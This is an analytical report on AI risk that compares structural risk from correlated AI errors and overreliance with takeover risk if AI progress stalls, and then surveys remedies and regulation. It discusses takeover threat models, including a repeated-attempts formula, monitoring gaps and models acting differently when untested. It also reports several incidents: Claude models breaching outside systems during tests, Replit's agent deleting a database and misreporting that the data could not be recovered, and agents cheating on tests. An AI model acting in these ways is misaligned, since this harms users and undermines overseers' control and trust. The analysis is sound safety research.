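| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
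| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

The last of these is the closest to ordinary error, because it covers AI systems that unintentionally produce incorrect information. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The severity scale may have left out something they cared about. The rankings may also differ because only experts in a given risk rated its severity, while all the experts could choose it as a top concern.

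These estimates set a low bar for catastrophic financial losses. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year's work would count, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The estimates can't be added together, because one disaster could involve several risks. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had volunteered, so they may have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

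Shared errors have caused losses on this scale before. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies used models that underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the United States at once. Banks and investors around the world relied on the resulting ratings, and the error helped cause a crisis that cost trillions of dollars. The experts in the Delphi study considered finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One expert explained that failures in these sectors have immediate, large-scale consequences.

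### From catastrophe to collapse

The world recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what else would have to go wrong for a disaster to be existential, meaning human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that reliance on shared models could make failures correlated, but argue that this alone does not show that the outcome would be existential.

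In the typical sequence, an AI failure has serious effects in the real world, those effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence. People live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster might leave some able to adapt. For example, a month-long power cut could kill a great many people in one country while other countries sent generators, fuel and engineers.

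A false nuclear alarm is probably the most direct way for one ordinary error to cause a global catastrophe, and such alarms have come close to causing one without AI. In November 1979, a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system reported only five missiles and a real attack would probably have involved more.

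An AI error could start a war in this way only if the warning system were wrong, other sensors agreed with it or went unchecked, and the officers and leaders who saw the alarm believed it and ordered a launch. The American and Chinese presidents added a political barrier in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement would not prevent a leader from acting on a wrong AI assessment.

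Several barriers give more protection if they fail independently. If a disaster has to get past six barriers and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is one in a million. If a shared weakness means that each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance is about 1.6%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability either, but the example shows how shared errors could matter even though such errors are not enough by themselves. In "Slopworld", AI recommends changing the warning system, checks its code and reassures the executive that it is safe, so three seemingly separate opinions might all contain the same mistake. In 1979, by contrast, the officers could consult sensors that the training exercise had not affected.

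Permanent loss of human influence could instead come about gradually, with no sudden disaster to alert anyone that a barrier had failed.

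## Would a jagged stall raise structural risk while lowering takeover risk?

A jagged stall would probably raise structural risk above today's level and would very probably leave takeover risk lower than if AI kept improving. These comparisons use different baselines. A stall would do little to lower takeover risk from today's level, because today's systems would still be in use. It also might not raise structural risk above what continued progress would bring, because although better AI would make fewer errors, people would depend on it more.

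### A simple model of the errors

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose people delegate a share $d$ of all work to AI, and a share $e$ of the delegated tasks contain an error that nobody catches. The share of all work with an uncaught AI error is then

$$E = d \times e$$

| Situation | Work delegated | Delegated tasks with an uncaught error | All work with an uncaught AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
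| Today | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Stall, while adoption continues | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Continued progress | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |

In the stall, errors triple from today's level because people delegate three times as much and the error rate stays the same. With continued progress, people delegate even more, but the error rate falls to a tenth of today's, so total errors fall to less than half of today's level. Continued progress is worse than the stall only if each error does more than 6.7 times as much harm as an error in the stall (3% divided by 0.45%).

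Extra delegation alone can't close that gap, because people can delegate at most 100% of their work. Even if they delegated all of it to the better AI, that AI would cause fewer errors than the stalled one unless its error rate stayed above 3%.

The total amount of work can grow, though, just as the amount of code at Anthropic has grown. If continued progress led society to do twice as much work as it would in a stall, each error would need to be only 3.3 times as harmful for progress to be the worse outcome.

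The table also leaves out human errors. If people make uncaught errors in 3% of the tasks they do themselves, the share of all work with an uncaught error, human or AI, is 3.4% today, 4.2% in the stall and 0.75% with continued progress. The stall then raises the total by about a quarter, although it triples AI errors. If people's error rate is 5%, the same as the AI's, the stall doesn't change the total, because AI errors replace human ones.

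Even then, the errors could become more dangerous, because AI errors are probably more correlated than human ones. If delegation rises from 20% to 60% during a stall, much more of society's work is exposed to those shared weaknesses. Continued progress might increase this risk more than a stall would, because people would delegate 90% of their work, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more of their errors in common.

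Recovery capacity also depends on how much work people still do. They do 80% of it today, 40% in the stall and 10% with continued progress. The better AI would fail less often, but fewer people would be in practice when it did. As a crude guess, the harm from each error might double whenever the share of work done by people halves. Each error would then do four times as much harm with continued progress as in the stall. That alone wouldn't make continued progress worse than the stall, but it would if the amount of work also doubled.

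### Why a stall could be worse than today

A stall would be worse than today only if people kept adopting AI after it stopped improving. This seems likely, because reorganising work around a new technology takes a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factories became much more productive only when their owners redesigned them around production lines.

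Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will change society over decades. On that timeline, most adoption would still be to come if AI stalled now. Reorganisation is also hard to reverse once a company has let go of the staff who used to do the work.

A stalled system could also seem good enough to trust. If an AI gets 5% of tasks wrong at random, a new user who delegates ten tasks has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. The user may then delegate more important work or stop checking. Errors of judgment are especially likely to escape notice, because it can take months to find out that a plan was bad.

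Skills could also fade if companies and workers stop investing in them because they expect AI to replace them soon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". The skills would become scarce before AI could do the job, and if AI then stalled, society would lack both the experts and the AI that was meant to replace them. This is plausible because the evidence of deskilling is strongest for people who are still learning.

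Pressure to fix the problem might drop, but this is less certain. Much of the alarm about AI in late 2026 concerns what more powerful systems might do. If AI stopped getting more powerful, the alarm might fade, along with some of the funding for tests and monitoring that also catch ordinary mistakes. But regulators might have more time for ordinary mistakes if they worried less about a takeover. There is no past stall of this kind to learn from.

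The pressure would probably last longest where people can trace harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety records contributed to both failures. A few companies are thin evidence, but a crash would plausibly hurt a carmaker's business. Social media companies have faced less pressure because researchers still disagree about how much harm their algorithms cause. Bad AI judgment in hiring or lending is probably more like social media, because the people it harms often can't tell that a mistake occurred.

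### Why a stall might not be worse than today

The main argument against the claim is that unreliable AI won't spread far. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" that has kept many promising systems out of practical use. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not let them learn from fatal mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

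If they are right, delegation might never reach 60%. At 30%, 1.5% of all work in the model would contain uncaught AI errors, half the earlier figure for the stall. If bad experiences pushed delegation back to 15%, the figure would be 0.75%, lower than today's. People might also keep delegating only the tasks where errors do little harm, so the number of errors could rise without much extra damage.

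Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Since then, AI has come to do most of the coding at Anthropic and has spread to medical notes in the NHS. These examples weaken their argument but don't refute it, because software companies can test code before using it and doctors can read the notes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens finds significant flaws in their essay but grants that there is a reliability gap and that adoption is slow.

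A bigger weakness is that a company can profit from using AI even when this harms other people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, pointing out that American meatpackers, mines and steamboat operators competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Their argument therefore works best where companies bear the cost of their own errors, either directly or because a regulator makes them.

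A stall would also give people time to learn how AI fails. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. In a stall, the same weaknesses might last for years, and professions could develop rules about them, as engineers have done for bridges and aircraft.

How much this would help depends on how predictable the failures are. With years of experience, users could learn which tasks an AI always fails and do those themselves. But when an AI's results on a task are mixed, as GPT-5's sometimes were, users could not predict whether a given attempt would succeed. If experience let people avoid half of the errors in the model, the stall's figure would fall from 3% to about 1.5%, still above today's 1%.

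### Could continued progress be worse than a stall?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI progress could leave people powerless without any sudden takeover, and their argument would apply even if AI made no errors.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep their support. In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to sell things that ordinary people want.

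If AI replaced people in nearly every role, these reasons would weaken. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would need its citizens much less. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which would make it harder to protect workers through politics. A company or official who insisted on keeping people involved would lose out to less careful rivals.

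In the milder version, people stay well off through investments or government payments but lose influence over what happens. In the more extreme version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might lead to human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to go less far. They think people will move into jobs that involve telling AI systems what to do and controlling how they do it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They consider inequality and the concentration of power serious risks, but unlikely to end civilisation. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI will also learn to do those jobs.

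In a jagged stall, AI mostly would not replace people in jobs that need the judgment it still lacked, so those workers would keep their wages and some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to become a better choice than people in almost every role, though it does not require a sudden jump in ability.

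*Gradual Disempowerment* also includes a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything. A stall while wages are still rising could leave them higher than full automation would, but nobody knows when wages would peak or whether the real economy would follow this path.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to think that continued progress could carry more structural risk than a stall, even if AI systems made far fewer errors. It would also count as a takeover if AI systems ended up with lasting control against people's wishes. A stall would lower the risk of both sudden and gradual takeover compared with continued progress, but it would not stop companies from weakening human influence in jobs AI can already do.

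### Would weak judgment prevent a takeover?

The best evidence that limited ability keeps takeover risk low comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

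Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low. The models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web. If limited ability is the main protection, a stall would preserve it, while continued progress will remove it unless alignment and safeguards improve quickly enough.

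But an AI with weak long-horizon judgment can still be highly capable in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument first on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Covert capabilities could keep improving in a jagged stall, because developers can train an AI on short hacking tasks with checkable results even if they can't improve its judgment.

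AI can already break into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Breaking into a system is only one step in a takeover, and these cases give no sign that Claude was attempting one. But they show that an AI that can't carry out a long plan could still do serious damage.

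A stall would also do little to prevent misuse. A person could plan a long attack and use AI for the individual steps, so the AI would not need much judgment. Such an attack would not be an AI takeover if people stayed in charge, but the victims might suffer just as much.

Weak judgment might not prevent a takeover if AI systems could try many times. Suppose a takeover plan has 100 steps, an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. An attempt then succeeds with a probability $p$ of about 0.6%. Copies of the AI keep trying until one succeeds or until people notice a failed attempt and shut them all down. If $q$ is the chance that people notice each failed attempt and act on it, the chance of an eventual takeover is

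$$P = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

| Chance that people notice and stop a failed attempt | Chance of an eventual takeover |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 37% |

These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the AI systems want to take over, so they are not estimates of the real risk. Under these assumptions, poor judgment protects people much better if someone is watching for failures. METR has some doubts about monitoring as well. Examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also missed a January incident in its first search for hacking incidents and found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

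The formula probably overstates the benefit of trying again. Copies of the same model may make the same mistake at the same step every time, so the thousandth attempt would be no more likely to succeed than the first. Such shared errors would help the defenders here, although they are a danger when society relies on AI.

A stall would probably leave takeover risk roughly where it is today. The risk might rise as companies gave AI systems more access, or fall as researchers learned to monitor them. It would very probably be lower than if progress continued, because an AI that can plan well and recover from mistakes would need far fewer attempts to succeed.

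### What if progress resumed after a stall?

A stall might not be permanent. If AI started improving again after years of growing dependence, people could find it harder to keep control than they would today.

One reason is that new systems could inherit the access of old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is unlikely partly because an AI has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. After a long stall, a company might already have given an AI agent control over its payments and suppliers. If the company then installed a more capable model as a routine upgrade, the new model would have the same permissions from its first day. It might pass all the tests the company had designed for its predecessor, even if it had learned to behave differently when nobody was testing it.

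Shutting AI down would also be more disruptive. If people delegated 60% of their work instead of 20%, turning off the systems would interrupt three times as much work, and fewer people would know how to do it themselves. Leaders who saw early signs of trouble might hesitate, or shut down only some of the systems. In the repeated-attempts model, this would lower $q$, the chance that people notice a failed attempt and act on it.

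*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, which resembles Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk. The return of rapid progress after a stall could be the final shock. If so, structural risk built up during the stall could raise takeover risk afterwards, so the two risks would not simply trade off against each other.

On the other hand, a stall would give researchers time they badly need. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Researchers might develop much better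 tests if they could study similar models for five years, and governments might have time to pass laws requiring those tests.

Existing assessments don't settle which effect would be larger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies employ many of the people best able to understand and stop a misbehaving agent, while a hospital or local government that had relied on AI for years would have far fewer.

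If AI keeps improving quickly, very capable systems may arrive while people still do most work themselves. Society would have less time to prepare for them but could more easily do without them. If progress stalled and then resumed, society would have more time to prepare but would find it harder to do without AI. Whether people ended up safer would depend on how they used the extra time, and they might waste it if the stall made AI seem less threatening.

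### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Many prominent forecasters expect rapid progress, not a stall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

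Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

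The estimate of 1.7 is sensitive to METR's numbers. METR would not have been surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.24 times. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this.

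Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research ability gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. A more detailed model gave a median of February 2027. These methods share some of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

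METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But it says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, is more worried. In a November lecture in Toronto, he described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a podcast in which Christiano said that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months on the current path and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

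Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They differ mainly about what limits its effects on society, which they think will lag behind new abilities because people and organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the most capable agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research.

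A jagged stall would occur if the gap between AI's performance on well-defined tasks and on open-ended work kept growing until progress on open-ended work stopped. The acceleration that METR measured does not rule this out, because most of the tests behind it have clear goals and checkable results. But AI still seems to be improving at work that requires judgment, such as OpenAI's internal research tasks and METR's evaluation-design exercise. A stall therefore looks unlikely soon unless something outside the technology causes it, such as a shortage of money or chips.

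Developers could also slow down on purpose. Christiano wants a pause, and Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or at least slow the development of the most advanced AI. Cotra says OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If companies and governments kept adopting existing AI during a pause, the pause could increase structural risk for the same reasons a stall could.

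The difference is that developers could use a pause to make existing systems more reliable. In the error model, if delegation rose from 20% to 60% during the pause, developers would have to cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.7% to keep the number of AI errors at today's level.

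## What would reduce the risk?

Organisations can reduce some of the risk, and benefit themselves, by testing AI systems before letting them act alone, keeping the systems' actions reversible and rehearsing how to work without them. Other remedies, such as using a wider variety of models or counting small errors across many companies, mostly benefit other people, so they probably won't happen unless a regulator or a very large buyer insists.

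### Minimum tests and reversible actions

The most direct remedy for unreliability is a minimum standard that an AI agent must meet before it can act without approval. Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues proposed this to the US government in Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful if a person approves its work but unacceptable if its output is final. For critical infrastructure, they think agents acting alone will probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and no agent came close when they wrote in March.

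IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, already ties the required reliability to how much harm a failure would do. At the lowest level, a device such as an emergency shut-off valve is allowed to fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, while at the highest level it must fail less than once in 10,000. Aviation and nuclear power have similar rules and good safety records, but AI agents have no comparable record yet.

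Testing to these standards takes a lot of time. An agent with a true error rate of $e$ gets through $n$ independent tests without an error with probability $(1-e)^n$. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below $e$, a tester needs about $3/e$ tests in a row without a failure, which is 3,000 tests for 99.9% reliability and 300,000 for 99.999%. At ten minutes per result, a person would need 500 hours to check 3,000 results and 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to check 300,000.

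Princeton CITP also recommends retesting at regular intervals, because updates can make a model less reliable even if its accuracy improves. In a jagged stall, testing would cost less because the same models would stay in use for longer. But a test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real work, and some agents cheat on tests.

Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm from each error but don't make errors less frequent. A company can cap an agent's refunds at $100, hold its payments for a day or have it work on a copy of a database. Replit's agent deleted a live database and wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored, but the user later recovered it. A delay also gives people time to stop a cascade.

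The main drawback is lost speed, since people often delegated the work to get it done faster. Delays also don't help with errors that nobody notices in time, and some actions can't be reversed, such as emailing a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

### Choosing models that fail differently

An organisation that uses one AI to review another should choose the reviewer partly by how much its mistakes differ from the first AI's. Suppose the first AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. The table compares two possible reviewers over 1,000 cases, with a person deciding whenever the reviewer and the first AI disagree.

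| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation between the models' errors | Cases both get wrong | Disagreements for a person to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 5% | 0.7 | 36 | 29 |
| Different model | 10% | 0.1 | 12 | 127 |

The different model is less accurate but leaves only a third as many shared errors. However, people have to settle more than four times as many disagreements. A company can estimate these numbers by running both models on old cases with known answers. Buying from two developers isn't enough by itself, since models from different developers often share errors.

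Developers might also be able to train accurate models that fail differently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, published in November 2026, Cohen and colleagues ask when a developer can do this with only one dataset. If several employers each use a model trained on that dataset and one model misjudges an applicant, the cause could be the data or random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values.

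If random choices cause most of the errors, the developer can retrain on the same data with new random choices and give each employer a different model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for training methods whose predictions depend little on which dataset they get. Suppose that one training run misjudges the applicant with probability $q$, which is below one half. Suppose also that with the random choices held fixed, two separate datasets lead to different predictions with probability at most $\rho$. Then the chance that all $k$ models misjudge the applicant is at most

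$$\left(2q+\sqrt{\rho}\right)^k$$

This limit holds for at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. For example, if $q$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that five models all misjudge the applicant is at most 0.24%. If all five employers used the same model, the chance would be 10%.

Retraining doesn't help if the data cause the error, for instance by leaving out a small group of qualified people. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to such a group, a dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a dataset of about 4,600 people.

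Separate datasets work better. If each of $k$ models learns from its own independent data, the chance that they all misjudge the applicant is $q^k$, or 0.001% in the example with five models. Splitting one dataset makes each model weaker because it has less data to learn from, but Cohen and colleagues use an earlier result to argue that two models trained on separate halves are often less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

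These are mathematical results about simple yes-or-no classifiers, and some assume that a perfect classifier exists among those the program can learn. A hiring vendor could fairly easily try splitting its data, but this would be much harder for developers of large language models, who train on much of the same internet text.

A company that uses one model to review another's work benefits directly if the two models are different, because it catches more of its own errors. It has much less reason to use a different model from its competitors. Suppose an insurer would lose $10,000 a year by switching from the most popular model to a less accurate one. The switch would reduce the expected cost of insurers all failing together by $50,000, but that saving would be spread evenly over 100 insurers. The insurer's share would be only $500, so it would lose $9,500 overall, even though the industry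 would gain $40,000.

Regulators can consider the whole industry and press firms to diversify their AI vendors. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes similar pressure on clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Governments could also buy AI from several developers. Neither approach works if products with different names run on the same underlying model.

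### Practising without AI

Aviation offers a model for preventing deskilling. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found that pilots were making more errors in manual flying. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots practise it on ordinary flights when the workload was low. The alert was only advice, and in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to check whether pilots were keeping up these skills.

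The pilots in Casner's simulator study mostly flew well by hand but struggled to navigate without the flight computer. Practice without AI should therefore include planning and diagnosing problems, not just routine steps. An accountant might occasionally prepare a full set of accounts, and a programmer might track down a bug.

Regular practice without AI need not reduce output much. If AI makes a worker 30% more productive, working without it one day in 20 reduces output by about 1%, and the loss can't exceed 5% however productive the AI makes the worker. But practice can't help an employer that has already let its skilled workers go, and nobody knows how much practice different professions need.

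AI tools can also be designed to preserve skill, as the guided mathematics tutor was. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty, and that software should make users stop to think, or require an extra click, before important decisions. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave them out. An extra click can also become automatic, as pressing "P" did for Therac-25 operators.

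### Fallbacks and second suppliers

An organisation can find out whether its dependence on AI is fragile by turning the AI off. Netflix has tested its servers this way since about 2011, using a program that shuts them down at random during working hours. Its engineers therefore have to build systems that can cope with losing a server.

A fallback doesn't have to replace everything the AI does. In the earlier customer-service example, staff could answer only 1,000 of the 10,000 daily queries. If 500 are urgent, and the company has decided in advance what counts as urgent, staff can keep answering those for as long as necessary. That is far cheaper than employing enough people to answer all 10,000. An afternoon's drill can show whether the plan works, but not whether staff could keep it up for three weeks.

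Contracts with several providers help if one service fails. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank wants financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. A second contract helps much less if both providers rent the same data centre, or if the second provider has no spare capacity. Reserving capacity costs money even when nobody uses it. A company could instead keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off, but the company would need to buy the hardware and test the model.

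### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. As ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, EU supervisors used these registers to identify critical suppliers, based on how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A single bank could not identify them this way because it sees only its own contracts.

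The supervisors named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including cloud, data centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM among them.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". It first applied to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, from 13 July 2026. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can demand information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added these five companies in November.

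Neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, by early December 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through their clouds, so the rules may cover some AI services indirectly. A bank that buys directly from a specialist developer has to manage the risk itself.

Regulators signalled at a Paris conference on 2 December that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms. British financial firms already use outside AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to them, according to a Bank of England and Financial Conduct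 Authority survey reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

Designation might reduce outages, but both regimes are so new that there is little evidence yet. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Supervising suppliers would therefore still leave financial firms to prevent most failures themselves.

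European regulators may also have limited control over companies based in America, as Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. The regulators couldn't stop the US government from ordering another withdrawal like the one in June. The rules also deal with whether a service keeps running, so an AI that stayed online but gave thousands of banks the same bad advice might not breach them. Hospitals, schools and employers have no equivalent regime.

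### Liability and incident reports

In the earlier model of delegation, users take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm from errors. Liability makes users pay for some of that harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved travellers. But the airline had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, and few people would bring a case for so little.

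Group claims can make small harms worth suing over. In May 2025, a US judge provisionally allowed job seekers aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. But a rejected applicant has to suspect that software was responsible, and then prove it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers harm such as injury and property damage, but not the loss of a job offer.

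Liability can also be too strict. If a hospital has to pay for an AI's mistakes but not for similar mistakes by its doctors, it may avoid an AI that would make fewer mistakes than the doctors do.

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought AI users and the public were the most exposed to AI risks, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for addressing them. The experts estimated that "pragmatic" measures by governments and companies would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states from about 17% to 7%, but they put no risk below 5% even with these measures. The survey didn't specify the measures, so its results don't show which ones would work.

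Incident reporting helps people find errors that don't lead to lawsuits. Princeton CITP recommends copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system instead of the aviation regulator, and people who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Analysts can find patterns across hundreds of minor incidents, each of which would have seemed unimportant to the pilot involved. However, the system can't reveal mistakes that nobody notices.

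AI laws mostly require a different kind of reporting. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and the text of the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Takes effect | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
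| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| High-risk rules in the EU AI Act | December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Companies that supply or use AI for these purposes | Manage risks, ensure accuracy and human oversight, report serious incidents |

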